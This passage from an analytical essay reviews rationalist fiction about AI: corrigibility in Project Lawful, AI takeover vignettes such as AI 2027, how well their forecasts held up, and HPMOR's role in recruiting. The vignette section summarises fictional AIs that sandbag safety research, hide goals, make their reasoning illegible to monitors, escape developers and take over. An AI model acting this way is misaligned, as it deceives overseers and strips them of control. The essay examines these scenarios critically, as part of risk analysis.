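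The largest gap concerns threats. Yudkowsky holds that ideal agents ignore threats so as not to encourage them, but may still commit to punishing an attack. L Rudolf L asks how anyone could draw that line mathematically, since a commitment that one side considers a deterrent is a threat to the other. His example is the Eisenhower administration's warning that it would answer a Soviet seizure of West Berlin with massive nuclear retaliation.

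The serial's ending depends on the gods' refusal to be blackmailed. Several of them could destroy Golarion, but none can gain by threatening to, because they all understand decision theory. They will bargain only with someone who really would rather destroy the world than leave it as it is, and they can check. Keltham would, because a large share of the dead in Golarion go to Hell and suffer forever. He makes himself a minor god, builds weapons from physics that the other gods don't know, and negotiates the closing of Hell. Nethys, the god of knowledge, wants him to win but has to avoid causing it. Nethys wouldn't destroy the world himself, so if he were behind Keltham's demand, the other gods would treat it as a threat from Nethys and reject it.

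This ingenious plot clearly defines a threat as something you would rather not carry out. The definition is less useful outside the story. Few Americans would have preferred nuclear war to losing West Berlin, so Eisenhower's warning would probably count as a threat, as would most nuclear deterrence. Governments also can't inspect each other's preferences the way the gods can.

### A machine that accepts correction

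AI researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction from its makers, including being switched off. *Project Lawful* first presents the idea in reverse, with followers accepting correction from gods far more intelligent than they are. The gods can send them only a little instruction, so a faithful priest has to work out how to let a god steer her. Aspexia Rugatonn, the head of the Chelish church, gets emotional just once, when somebody finally explains corrigibility as well as she could have.

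Another passage sets out how dath ilan would build a corrigible machine, a plan Keltham knows nothing about. In an extract collected in *How dath ilan coordinates around solving AI alignment*, he begins to wonder why he has never heard anyone at home speculate about superintelligent agents, when the idea is so obvious. His civilization has hidden the subject from nearly everyone while a secret project works on it. In an emergency, the project would build a limited AI for a single task, with every safeguard it had invented.

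The passage lists the principles such a machine should follow. It shouldn't be conscious, because it would be wrong to use a conscious being this way. Its task should be limited in time, space and effort. It should look for an adequate solution rather than the best one, and change as little else as possible. Its operators must be able to shut it down. A program built like this to run the clinic would stop once waiting times were reasonable and would have no reason to lock the door.

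Before publishing the passage, Yudkowsky challenged LessWrong readers to write their own lists, in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*. ("Tag" is the glowfic word for a post.) He doubted that the exercise would persuade anyone, but several researchers took it seriously. Jan Kulveit suggested using tripwires to penalize an AI for tampering with unrelated parts of its surroundings, having small, fast systems watch it, and keeping it unsure whether it was in a simulation. Another reader expanded his answer into a separate post, *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled*.

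Other respondents questioned the exercise. One warned that some principles for designers would be dangerous as goals for the machine. An AI that pursued low impact, for example, might try to stop people from changing anything. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano expected comparisons between the lists to come down to taste, and thought corrigibility was more likely to be one clear property than a collection of safeguards. When Yudkowsky's list appeared, one reader didn't see it as clearly better than the others. Some doubted that anyone could build a highly intelligent machine and be sure it wasn't conscious. The story gave researchers a useful prompt, but neither it nor the replies offered a way to find out which list would work.

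The plot may teach some of this better than the list does. A commenter on *Review Planecrash* says that many readers understood corrigibility before they reached the passage, and had learned why rewarding a mind for nice, readable thoughts makes its thoughts less informative. Cheliax reads its people's minds and punishes disloyalty. A student named Peranza, who wishes dath ilan were as kind as Keltham says, concludes that she must never think anything again. Her superiors have made her harder to read without making her loyal, and developers who train an AI not to have suspicious thoughts could do the same.

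### Whose world is it?

Keltham supports much of his advice with reports from home. He says that cities in dath ilan have tried letting everyone vote directly on decisions, and that it works with fifty people but not with ten thousand. Voters there instead give their votes to a Delegate, who ideally represents 50 to 200 voters and so has time to talk to each one. Two more layers, the Electors and the Representatives, stand between the Delegates and the nine Legislators at the top. People also regularly rehearse overthrowing the government, and Keltham is confident that they would all rise against a tyrant at the same moment, for example during a solar eclipse.

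L Rudolf L gives this system more space than anything else in the review and thinks Yudkowsky is underrated as a political thinker. Some of its features, such as being able to talk to the person who holds your vote, are appealing even outside the fiction. But Yudkowsky invented the trials in those cities, along with their results and the citizens. L Rudolf L describes dath ilan's premise as a world where the average person is Eliezer Yudkowsky, and many systems might work with a population like that.

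In the comments, L Rudolf L extends the criticism to Golarion, whose gods seem to him fine-tuned to make functional decision theory and corrigibility important. He adds that writers can hardly avoid this, since they write the world as they think it works. A second author helps only a little. Lintamande can make Carissa resist Keltham's ideas or misuse them, but she is still writing in a world where clear thinking is nearly always rewarded.

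Few people will read far enough to judge *Project Lawful*, because of its content and its length. The first thread's warning, quoted on Glowfic Wiki, lists torture, abuse and "approximately every other way in which people can wrong one another." Fans hesitate to recommend the serial because the romance between Keltham and Carissa involves a good deal of sadomasochism. The length puts off even people who like long books. One commenter on the review had spent 16 months making a podcast about a novel of 1.6 million words, but gave up on *Project Lawful* after 200,000. He liked the mathematics but complained that he had read the equivalent of two novels and got about as much plot as he would expect from 25,000 words. He blamed the format, which he thought was more fun to write than to read.

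Others enjoyed it so much that they went on to read more glowfic, and several wanted a version half or a third as long. The reader who asked *How can I efficiently read all the dath ilan worldbuilding* had stopped after 30 pages and wanted a list of links to the relevant passages.

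## Stories of how AI might take over

A takeover vignette is a short story, with dated events, about how AI systems might come to control the world. It is set in our world, with companies and governments much like the real ones, whereas *Project Lawful* is set in a world where gods can check each other's intentions. The author offers the vignette as a plausible example, not as a forecast of every detail.

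A forecaster makes a prediction that can later be checked, such as that a model will score 85 percent on a certain test by the middle of 2025, and ideally gives it a probability. A vignette contains dozens of such predictions, mixed with guesses about politics and motives that few people would bet on separately. Dates and company names would only be a distraction in a thought experiment like the burning building. A novelist can choose an exciting event over a likely one, but a vignette writer is supposed to choose the likely one, even if it's dull.

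In June 2021 AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, held a two-day online workshop for writing vignettes. The vignettes did not need literary merit or even realistic views, because participants were meant to write something down and then improve it. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) lists several aims, the first of which is to check that abstract views about AI, whether hopeful or predicting extinction, have plausible concrete versions. AI Impacts' *Fiction relevant to AI futurism* distinguishes vignettes, which writers revise for realism in response to criticism, from mainstream entertainment.

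LessWrong's *AI Risk Concrete Stories* page collects stories of this kind and describes a different purpose for them, to make abstract risks "more tangible and relatable." The two purposes can conflict, because a story can make a risk feel real without showing that it is likely.

### The main examples

Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021) came out of the workshop. It describes AI year by year from 2022 and stops in 2026, before anything catastrophic happens. In a later comment, Kokotajlo said that AI takes over in his unfinished 2027 chapter, which he had found difficult and confusing to write. He suspected that many readers who thought advanced AI was at least twenty years away had accepted the story without noticing how close its AIs already were to speeding up AI research and taking control.

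Gwern Branwen's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) covers the takeover itself and reads much more like a short story. An experiment at a large technology company produces a system trained on a lot of text about AI. The system considers that it might be Clippy, the paperclip AI, and finds that behaving like Clippy would earn it an enormous score. Real models are also trained on such stories. Branwen links the steps to the real machine learning papers they are based on.

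Scott Alexander's *Tales of Takeover in CCF-World* (2023) assumes a slower change, in which AI takes several years to go from doing a fifth of human mental work to doing all of it. CCF stands for "compute-centric framework", the researcher Tom Davidson's model of AI progress. In this world, several generations of AI are working throughout the economy before any one AI could seize power alone. Alexander sketches various outcomes, which depend largely on whether the AIs would cooperate with each other or with people.

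Two of the 2025 stories each follow one company's AI as it escapes human control. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, posted *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* on LessWrong in February. The other story, about an AI called Sable, is the middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which also contains parables.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AIs that speed up its own research, and each version helps to produce the next. OpenBrain writes down how its AIs should behave, but it can't check whether they have internalized those rules or only appear to have. Training mostly rewards finished tasks. A small part rewards honesty, but where answers are hard to check, the graders can't distinguish an honest report from a convincing but dishonest one.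 By September 2027 the fourth version, Agent-4, cares about succeeding at tasks and advancing AI research, and it treats everything else as an annoying constraint. It doesn't try to escape, because OpenBrain is going to let it design its successor, which it plans to make loyal to Agent-4.

OpenBrain's monitors find signs that Agent-4 has been deliberately doing some safety research badly. Random disturbances to an AI's network should make its work worse, but they make Agent-4 better at this research. The evidence is circumstantial, though, and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The story then splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain races ahead and the AIs eventually kill everyone. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and people remain in control, but only a few of them hold power.

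| Vignette | Date | The AI | What goes wrong | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What 2026 looks like* | August 2021 | Chatbots and assistants | AI propaganda leaves governments unable to act, and developers fix only the faults they can see | Stops in 2026, with a takeover in the unpublished draft for 2027 |
| *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* | March 2022 | One experimental system | It finds that acting like a fictional rogue AI would score highly | Human extinction |
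| *Tales of Takeover in CCF-World* | 2023 | Many AIs of several generations | Their goals differ from people's, and they may join forces | Varies |
| *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* | February 2025 | One company's computer-using agent | Training for results distorts its goals | Most people die, and the AI keeps a few survivors |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Hundreds of thousands of copies of an AI researcher | Training rewards results and the appearance of honesty | Extinction, or lasting power for a few people |
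| The Sable story | September 2025 | One company's reasoning model | It acquires goals nobody intended and hides them | Human extinction |

Kokotajlo's team says that neither ending of *AI 2027* is a recommendation. The team published its recommendation in 2026 as *AI 2040: Plan A*. In that story, according to Rodriguez and Cox, the United States and China make a verifiable agreement that delays superintelligence until 2040. Unlike *AI 2027*, it is about what people should do, so readers can't judge whether it is right by the speed of AI progress in 2026.

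### What an author learns by writing one

Kokotajlo wrote his chapter on 2022, then wrote 2023 as if everything in it had happened. He points out that most authors begin with an ending and arrange the story to reach it, but real events don't happen in order to prove a point. He quotes the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who wanted someone to write out a path to advanced AI with world GDP for each year. Shlegeris said he couldn't write a consistent one, except for a ridiculously fast takeoff.

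A good argument for writing stories about AI takeover is that they make vague ideas specific. Someone can hold a view about "slow takeoff" for years without noticing that they have no idea what happens in its third year. Two people can also argue about the phrase while picturing different events, and find out only when each writes a story.

Writing a story can also raise new questions. In 2026 Kokotajlo went through his old predictions with the editor Clara Collier for Asterisk (Collier 2026, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*). He said he had wondered what chatbots would say about their own feelings only because he had reached that part of the story. He guessed that companies would start by making them deny having any, and that users would find this boring and push them toward more interesting answers. He now considers that guess partly right.

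A story exposes a gap in its author's reasoning only if the author thinks to look there. In Kokotajlo's story, AI assistants were playing video games with their owners by 2026. He never estimated how much it would cost to run a model on all that video, or how little a company would earn from it, and he told Collier that he should have.

Concrete claims also let other people raise objections that they couldn't raise to a bare prediction that AI will be transformative. Kokotajlo said in the comments that his story would probably have continued to a swarm of solar collectors around the sun by about 2028 or 2029, and he cited a paper on taking Mercury apart for materials. A commenter called weverka objected that the plan involved sending 10²⁴ watts to the planet, most of which would turn into heat. weverka greatly exaggerated the problem by getting the relative sizes of Mercury and the sun badly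 wrong, but to radiate that much heat, Mercury's surface would still have to be at about 22,000 kelvins, nearly four times as hot as the surface of the sun, and the machinery would melt. Kokotajlo conceded that the paper should have dealt with this.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote *AI 2027* in the same way, then scrapped that draft and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than a hundred people. They say they weren't trying to reach any particular ending, but that is true only of the first ending. They wrote the second, the slowdown, to show how people might stay in control, so it is closer to working backward from a chosen ending, which Kokotajlo had warned against.

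### Ten steps at 90 percent

Suppose that a vignette has ten steps and that each has a 90 percent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

A reader who finds every step convincing should still think the story as a whole is probably false. With twenty such steps, the chance that it is true is about 12 percent.

Readers tend to find a story more likely when it is more detailed, although adding detail can't make it more likely. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group's estimates were about three times as high, although its scenario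 included the first group's. The invasion gave people a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine, and vignettes about AI takeover consist almost entirely of such reasons.

Kokotajlo acknowledged to Collier that a complete story is far less likely to be true than a few specific claims, and that each added layer of speculation makes the story less probable.

The usual reply is that one path stands for many. If a step fails, something else may do the same job, and the story can reach the same ending by another route. Suppose a failed step has a substitute with probability *r*. The chance of reaching the ending is then

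(0.9 + 0.1*r*)¹⁰.

If *r* is zero, the probability is the original 35 percent. It rises to about 60 percent if half of all failed steps have a substitute, and to about 82 percent if four in five do. The story's ending may therefore be likely even though the story is unlikely to happen exactly as written.

The plot of *AI 2027* includes a step that is partly replaceable. In March 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain lets its AIs think in long lists of numbers instead of words. These carry over a thousand times more information per step, but people can't read them. *AI 2027* concedes that this may never happen and suggests substitutes, such as AIs that learn to think in an artificial language or to make their written reasoning look harmless. It also says that if none of these happens, and the AIs that first automate AI research mostly think in honest English, bad goals would be much easier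 to notice and the story would be more hopeful.

The reply doesn't work for a step that every path needs. Suppose that each of the ten steps has a 90 percent chance of happening, that three have no substitute, and that the other seven have one four times in five. The chance of the ending is then 0.9³ × 0.98⁷, or about 63 percent. If a skeptic gives one of the three essential steps a 50 percent chance, the total falls back to 35 percent, and inventing more substitutes for the other seven hardly raises it. These figures are made up, but they show why it is more useful to argue about a vignette's essential steps than about the others.

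In all the stories that end in a takeover, training gives AIs goals that conflict with people's interests, and those AIs or their successors become far more capable than people before anyone corrects them. A reader who doubts either step has little reason to care how the rest of the plot works. Other steps are not essential. Clymer's AI and Sable escape from the companies that built them, but Agent-4 never needs to. Agent-4 doesn't need secrecy either, since its monitors catch it and OpenBrain continues anyway because of the race with China.

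Yudkowsky and Soares give the boldest version of the reply. They don't expect events to follow the Sable story, but they think the ending is much easier to predict than the events leading to it, just as a beginner playing a chess master can expect to lose without knowing the moves. Like Mr. Humman's game in Skewers, the chess comparison assumes that humans and AI are opponents, which is one of the disputed steps in the argument.

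A story in which a company notices a problem and fixes it could stand for many similar stories, just as a story of disaster could. The number of ways to reach disaster therefore proves little unless someone compares it with the number of ways to avoid it. Vignettes by people with the same assumptions don't count as independent evidence either. It's more useful to change one assumption and see what follows. AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, does this in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) by giving OpenBrain two rivals that are only a month behind.

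### How the 2021 story turned out

Kokotajlo expected reality to diverge from his story quickly. He challenged anyone who later criticized him for this to produce an equally detailed story from 2021 that had proved more accurate.

| What happens in the story | Year in the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and companies soon earn the money back | 2023 | Roughly right: training costs passed $100 million, and OpenAI's annual revenue rate passed $2 billion by the end of 2023 |
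| The United States and China fight over chips with export controls | 2024 | Right, but the US controls came in late 2022 |
| New factories ease the chip shortage | 2024 | Wrong: nearly all the factories were late, and the shortage got worse |
| An AI plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, as well as human experts | 2025 | Happened in 2022, though the AI's opponents didn't know what it was |
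| Developers make models think for longer instead of making them bigger | 2025 | Right |
| AI propaganda and censorship divide the internet into four political territories | 2024–2026 | Mostly wrong |
| AI assistants become useful, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly | 2026 | Right, though the number of people is too low |
| AI hasn't yet sped up world economic growth | 2026 | Right |

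This is an impressive record for someone writing more than a year before ChatGPT. Kokotajlo was most accurate about what developers would do with language models. He reasoned that a program that predicts text could be trained to converse, then to write notes to itself while working on a problem, and then to work in teams with other copies, which is roughly what happened. He was wrong more often about what other people would do with the technology. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander writes that Kokotajlo "got it all right," then immediately lists exceptions: the dates of the chip controls and the Diplomacy result, and the missing propaganda.

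Some of the other judgments are generous. Kokotajlo reminded Collier that he had also predicted no self-driving cars, but by 2025 driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American cities. His story seems to have Kamala Harris winning the 2024 election. It also includes nothing like AI's progress in mathematics in 2026, when AI solved hundreds of important open problems.

Kokotajlo's challenge is a fair way to judge him against critics who wrote nothing, but people are more likely to remember a vignette that did well. To judge vignettes as a form, someone would have to score all of them from that period. Even then, the scores would be little evidence about takeover, since Kokotajlo never published that part of his. Collier asked him how much his success should raise her confidence in *AI 2027*, and he said the answer was neither zero nor infinite. The newer story covers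 fewer years but more technological change, which he thinks could make it harder to get right.

### How AI 2027 is doing

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) compared the first year of their scenario with actual events. They found that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule, and that progress on the measurable ones was about 65 percent as fast as predicted. At that rate, the events the scenario places between April 2025 and the end of 2027 would take until the middle of 2029.

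The individual predictions vary in accuracy. The scenario's coding agents score 85 percent on a standard test of fixing software by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI reached a value of $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than its fictional counterpart, but its revenue was running at about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

The length of the coding tasks that AI can complete grew almost exactly as fast as the team's forecasting model predicted, but only about two-thirds as fast as their published graph showed, which contained an error. A critic can reasonably judge the forecast by the graph, since that's what readers saw.

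Later data raised the overall figure. A preliminary update in July put it at about 75 percent, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70 to 90 percent.

The scenario looks even better when compared with other forecasts. In October the writer Benjamin Todd checked forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself against 18 months of progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), he found that nearly everyone had expected AI to advance more slowly than it did, and he ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts. Even this supposedly extreme story underestimated revenue. It has the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion. Todd's overall figure of 70 to 90 percent isn't independent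 confirmation, because he took it from the scenario's own authors.

In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which was five months ahead of the scenario. This figure was based on work by METR, an independent organization that tests AI systems. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80 percent of the acceleration. METR wouldn't have been surprised by any overall speedup from 1.3 to 3 times, so the lead is very uncertain. But less than three months earlier, even the team's most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance of AI speeding up progress this much by November.

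The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have moved back and forth. In April 2025 its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, though their median estimates were somewhat later. By February 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding was 2029. By August it was November 2027, while Lifland's was still January 2030. In November they all forecast that an AI able to replace a company's best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. In the scenario this happens in August 2027. They deserve credit for publishing these revisions, but such large changes within a year are a reason not to take the scenario's dates very literally.

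Most of the predictions scored so far come from the part of the story that was easier to predict. "AI 2027" says that its account up to the end of 2026 is better grounded than the rest because it could extend existing trends in computing power and test scores. An AI company's revenue is not evidence of whether its models will acquire goals like Agent-4's.

Karthik Tadepalli, who had written an explainer largely confirming METR's findings, makes a similar point about the November revision in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). Tadepalli argues that faster progress at Anthropic is evidence that AI can automate AI research, but not that this will quickly produce an AI better than the top experts in every field. People who expect superintelligence to take longer often think it will need data from outside AI research, which could be slow to collect however good the automated researchers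 are. METR's report didn't examine that step, so Tadepalli thinks it gives those people no reason to change their minds.

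## Did the fiction bring people into the field?

A story can persuade someone to work on AI safety even if it is a poor forecast. Yudkowsky openly hoped that HPMOR would persuade some of its readers. As the novel was ending, he told them that his institute needed an executive who could start and run complicated projects alone, and that it was "very much looking for competent mathematicians."

Some people in AI safety now credit the novel with much of the field's growth. For that to be right, many people must have read it, and some of them must have gone on to LessWrong or somewhere like it, come to worry about AI there, and then done useful work they wouldn't otherwise have done. There is good evidence that readers went on to LessWrong, but much weaker evidence for what they did next.

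### How people found LessWrong

LessWrong's users have surveyed themselves since 2009. Scott Alexander ran most of the early surveys, according to LessWrong's *Surveys* page, and a user called Screwtape revived the tradition in 2022. Respondents say how they found the site by picking one answer from a list that includes HPMOR.

| Survey | Responses | Share who came through HPMOR | Margin of error |
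|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1,195 | 22.1% | ±2 points |
| 2013 | 1,636 | about a quarter | ±2 points |
| 2022 | 186 | 28.8% | ±7 points |
| 2023 | 558 | 28.5% | ±4 points |

The margins assume a random sample of LessWrong's users, which none of these surveys had, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Screwtape's *2022 Survey Results* (2023) lists 51 people who came through HPMOR and 29 who came through a search engine, the next most common answer. In the 2023 survey, 149 respondents had come through the novel and 85 through Alexander's blog, although Yudkowsky had finished HPMOR eight years before. The quarter of the 2013 sample who came through HPMOR amounts to about 400 people. That is a minimum, since many users never took the survey, and it is the firmest figure available for the influence of this fiction.

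The apparent rise from 22 to 28 percent may not be real. Only 186 people answered in 2022, 172 of them in the first week, so they were probably unusually attached to the site. In the 2023 results, 21.5 percent of respondents who had joined in the previous five years came through HPMOR, and 18.5 percent came through Alexander's blog. Among everyone else, the share for HPMOR works out to about 38 percent. Screwtape suspects that the novel is bringing in fewer people than it once did because Harry Potter fan fiction has already reached most of the people it can reach. But the figures would look the same if people who came through HPMOR stayed longer than others.

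The way Screwtape advertised the 2023 survey could have inflated the figure. One of the most effective announcements was on the Bayesian Conspiracy, a podcast whose host, Eneasz Brodski, also voices Harry in the audio version of HPMOR, so its listeners are not a neutral sample. But only 16 respondents said they had found the survey through the podcast. Even if all 16 had come to LessWrong through HPMOR, leaving them out would lower HPMOR's share only to about 26 percent.

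People also misremember. Four respondents who had been in the community for five years or less said they had been there since the Overcoming Bias days, which ended in 2009. A few such mistakes don't matter much because one answer is so far ahead.

If a quarter of LessWrong's users came through HPMOR, it would be a more serious mistake to conclude that a quarter of HPMOR's readers went to LessWrong. Suppose 100,000 people read the novel and 1,000 of them ended up on the forum. Those 1,000 could be a quarter of the forum's users and still only 1 percent of the novel's readers. *2022 Survey Results* warns against the same confusion when it discusses respondents who thought that shape-shifting lizards might control the world.

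No other story brought in nearly as many people. In the surveys that offered "other fiction" as an answer, only about 1 percent of respondents chose it. Screwtape wonders whether this is because HPMOR was far better known among Harry Potter fans than *Friendship is Optimal* was among My Little Pony fans or *The Metropolitan Man* among Superman fans, or because Yudkowsky told his readers to visit LessWrong. He remembers finding the site through a note inviting readers there, but when he checked the notes, he found the invitation in only one or two. However, every chapter carried Yudkowsky's pen name, "Less Wrong."

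Screwtape suggests that another author could test this by adding a link to a popular story, which would take little effort. If the byline was the main thing that brought readers in, the surveys measure the success of an advertisement as much as the persuasive power of the story it was attached to. The other stories could also have changed the minds of people who were already on the forum, which this question can't measure.

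### From LessWrong to AI safety

People who found LessWrong through HPMOR did not necessarily go on to work on AI safety. In the 2022 survey, 32 people said they worked or studied in AI, but the published totals don't show how many of them were among the 51 who came through HPMOR. Even that overlap wouldn't show how many were in AI safety, because the "AI" category also includes people who build AI.

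For some readers, a community built around fiction is the one that matters most. When the 2023 survey asked people to name the most important community in their lives, six named glowfic and five named AI safety. Family and friends were far more common answers.

The effective altruism movement, which looks for ways to do the most good with money and careers, is another major source of people for AI safety. In its 2018 survey, 2,593 people said how they had first heard of it. Personal contacts were the largest named source, at 16 percent, with LessWrong and the careers organization 80,000 Hours also near the top. LessWrong brought in a large share of newcomers until about 2015, after which even the number it brought in each year fell. In 2018, a quarter of newcomers came through 80,000 Hours.

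Someone who went from HPMOR to LessWrong and then to effective altruism would have answered "LessWrong," so these figures don't show how much the novel contributed. They do limit it, because HPMOR is unlikely to have brought in people who first heard of the movement from 80,000 Hours, unless they had read the novel without following it up. The survey also found little sign that people from one source became more deeply involved than people from another, which gives no reason to think that recruits from LessWrong were especially committed or that they drifted away.

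Individual stories add some detail that the totals leave out. One former medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad wrote in 2025 that reading HPMOR ten years earlier was part of the reason they got into AI safety. The AI researcher Sonia Joseph first read the novel at 14 and later moved to the San Francisco Bay Area to work on AI. Her story supports the claim that the book can draw a young reader toward the field, though she became a public critic of how the local scene treated women.

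Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days in November 2023, is a less useful example. He is a fan of HPMOR, and Yudkowsky named a minor character after him. But Shear had made his career by founding the video streaming company Twitch, so his case shows that the novel had influential readers, not that it led to his job at OpenAI.

### A prize for young mathematicians

In 2019 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on risks to humanity's future, recommended spending $28,000 on copies of HPMOR. Mikhail Yagudin had applied for the money on behalf of a Russian effective altruism group. The organizers of the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in Kyiv and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad in Saint Petersburg had agreed to hand out the books as prizes if he found a sponsor. The money would buy books for about 650 contestants, at $43 a copy.

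Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who wrote the case for the grant, divided it into three questions: how the novel affects its readers, whether these contestants were a good audience, and whether Yagudin's team could carry out the plan. He thought the novel taught scientific and quantitative thinking in an engaging way, but based this on his own observations and his views about teaching rationality rather than on a study. He was most confident about the audience, because contestants are extremely able and still young enough to change direction, and he had found those he met at summer programs altruistic and ambitious. He considered the team the weakest part of the case because he didn't know Yagudin and had no strong endorsement of him.

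The recommendation drew a long and angry reply on the EA Forum. The critic argued that a movement that advertises evidence and careful analysis had produced neither. If the aim was to interest the contestants in effective altruism, there were cheaper books actually about it, and the philosopher Peter Singer's TED talk was free. If the aim was to teach them to reason, they were the people who needed the least help. The critic thought a newcomer who read about the grant would lose faith in the whole movement.

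Defenders had a good answer to the point about cheaper books. The organizers had read HPMOR and liked it, and they would not have given out a book of advocacy as a prize. On the subject of reasoning, one defender said that many of his fellow students at Oxford could calculate superbly but couldn't apply the mathematics to a practical problem. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that a novel fixes the problem.

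Habryka also denied that the grant was for recruitment, and said it would be wrong to pressure high-school students to join a movement. Yagudin's plan is harder to reconcile with this, because he proposed including a leaflet about rationality and effective altruism with the books. When the critic complained that HPMOR had little to do with effective altruism, Yagudin replied that he hoped the leaflet and summer programs would make up for it.

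The disagreement is easier to see with numbers. Suppose that 30 percent of the 650 contestants read the novel, a tenth of those readers come to take the risks of AI seriously, a tenth of those go to work on them, and half of these wouldn't have done so otherwise. The grant would then produce

650 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 1

extra researcher for $28,000. In the same round the fund gave several researchers $30,000 each, so that would be a bargain. But if each of the four fractions is half as large, the expected number falls to about 0.06, and the price of one extra researcher rises to around $460,000. All of these fractions are invented, and nobody in the argument had better ones. Habryka could reasonably call the grant a good bet, and the critic could reasonably ask why anyone should believe him.

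The fund never paid for the books, because a private donor did. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which had to approve the fund's grants, hadn't yet decided about this one, so neither the critics nor the Centre stopped it. The fund's managers had recommended grants totaling $923,150, but the final total in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) is $875,150. The $48,000 difference is the $28,000 for HPMOR plus $20,000 for an unrelated project.

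The pandemic then forced the 2020 olympiad online, which presumably disrupted the plan to hand out heavy sets of books in Saint Petersburg. The project provides little evidence about the novel's effect, because its organizers apparently had no way to contact the contestants afterward.

### The Russian edition

People often confuse that grant with an unrelated and much larger distribution of HPMOR in Russia. Mikhail Samin, who now runs two small AI safety nonprofits, raised money from the public in 2018 to print the novel in Russian. He describes it as the most successful crowdfunding campaign in the country's history at the time. It paid for 21,000 three-volume copies, or 63,000 books.

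Habryka had cited the people behind this printing as one reason he trusted Yagudin's team, and believed the two groups were coordinating. Samin says they weren't, and that he was surprised to learn of the grant. He also says he used no money from effective altruism funders to print his books.

The campaign for HPMOR raised a good deal of money, but the money went into producing and delivering more copies of the book. Samin had promised to spend at least as much on books and shipping as the public gave him. When the public's money ran out, he and his colleagues spent about 2.2 million rubles of their own, partly on two nonfiction books about the dangers of AI and other catastrophes, Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*.

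By January 2025 they had distributed about 15,000 copies, most of them to people who had backed the campaign. Another 2,126 had gone to libraries that asked for them. About 1,500 current and former students had received the novel after winning Russian or international olympiads in mathematics, computer science, physics, biology or chemistry. More than 60 of them were medalists from the international competitions in mathematics and computer science. Samin had begun sending books to winners in December 2022, at around $5 a delivery.

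Samin had the winners' addresses but no plan for following up with them. In *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners* (2025), he asked for someone who spoke Russian and understood the risks of AI to contact the most promising winners. Until then, the only follow-up had been an email telling some of those still at school about a fellowship, which a couple of them won. About 6,000 copies were left over, and Samin asked for ideas about what to do with them.

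People who replied disagreed widely. One critic treated the 1,500 winners as the result of the 2019 grant and called the grant a poor use of money. A former International Mathematical Olympiad medalist doubted that olympiad winners were a particularly useful audience, or that giving the novel to future researchers had any value. The medalist whose career owed something to HPMOR thought the plan was extremely reasonable.

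Samin makes the strongest claim. In his experience, nearly everyone of Russian origin now working on AI safety got into it because of HPMOR. He thinks the novel's lessons about AI matter less than the way it makes people with this background more inclined to try to save the world. He also mentions that Russia's largest broker celebrated a New Year by advertising the novel and quoting Yudkowsky, so the book is evidently known well outside the rationalist community.

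Samin's claim deserves some weight because he knows the people involved, and the group is small enough that one person could know most of it. But he printed HPMOR in Russian, so he is especially likely to meet people who love it, and people who talk to him have a reason to mention it. Someone could check his claim by listing researchers of Russian origin who have published papers and asking each how they got started, without mentioning the novel.

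Habryka's impression was less encouraging in 2019, when he recommended a separate $50,000 grant to a community center in Moscow that held rationality events for about 100 people a week. He found the Russian community surprisingly large and praised it for translating HPMOR and distributing thousands of copies. But he was somewhat concerned that he hadn't heard of any major insights or unusually talented people coming from it. He attributed much of this to the language barrier, and the printed books had been out for only a short time. By then the novel had clearly won readers and helped build a community in Russia, but its contribution to research was hard to see from outside.

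Samin's group normally asks people to fill in a feedback form some time after their books arrive. In May 2026 he published data on what the olympiad winners thought of the novel. Favorable opinions mainly show that people read the book and liked it, and Samin acknowledges that its long-term effect is harder to measure. By then his group had also bought 1,500 copies of the Russian translation of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and offered them to about 1,700 winners who already had HPMOR. If some of those winners go into AI safety, it will be hard to tell which book, if either, was responsible.

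### Would they have come anyway?

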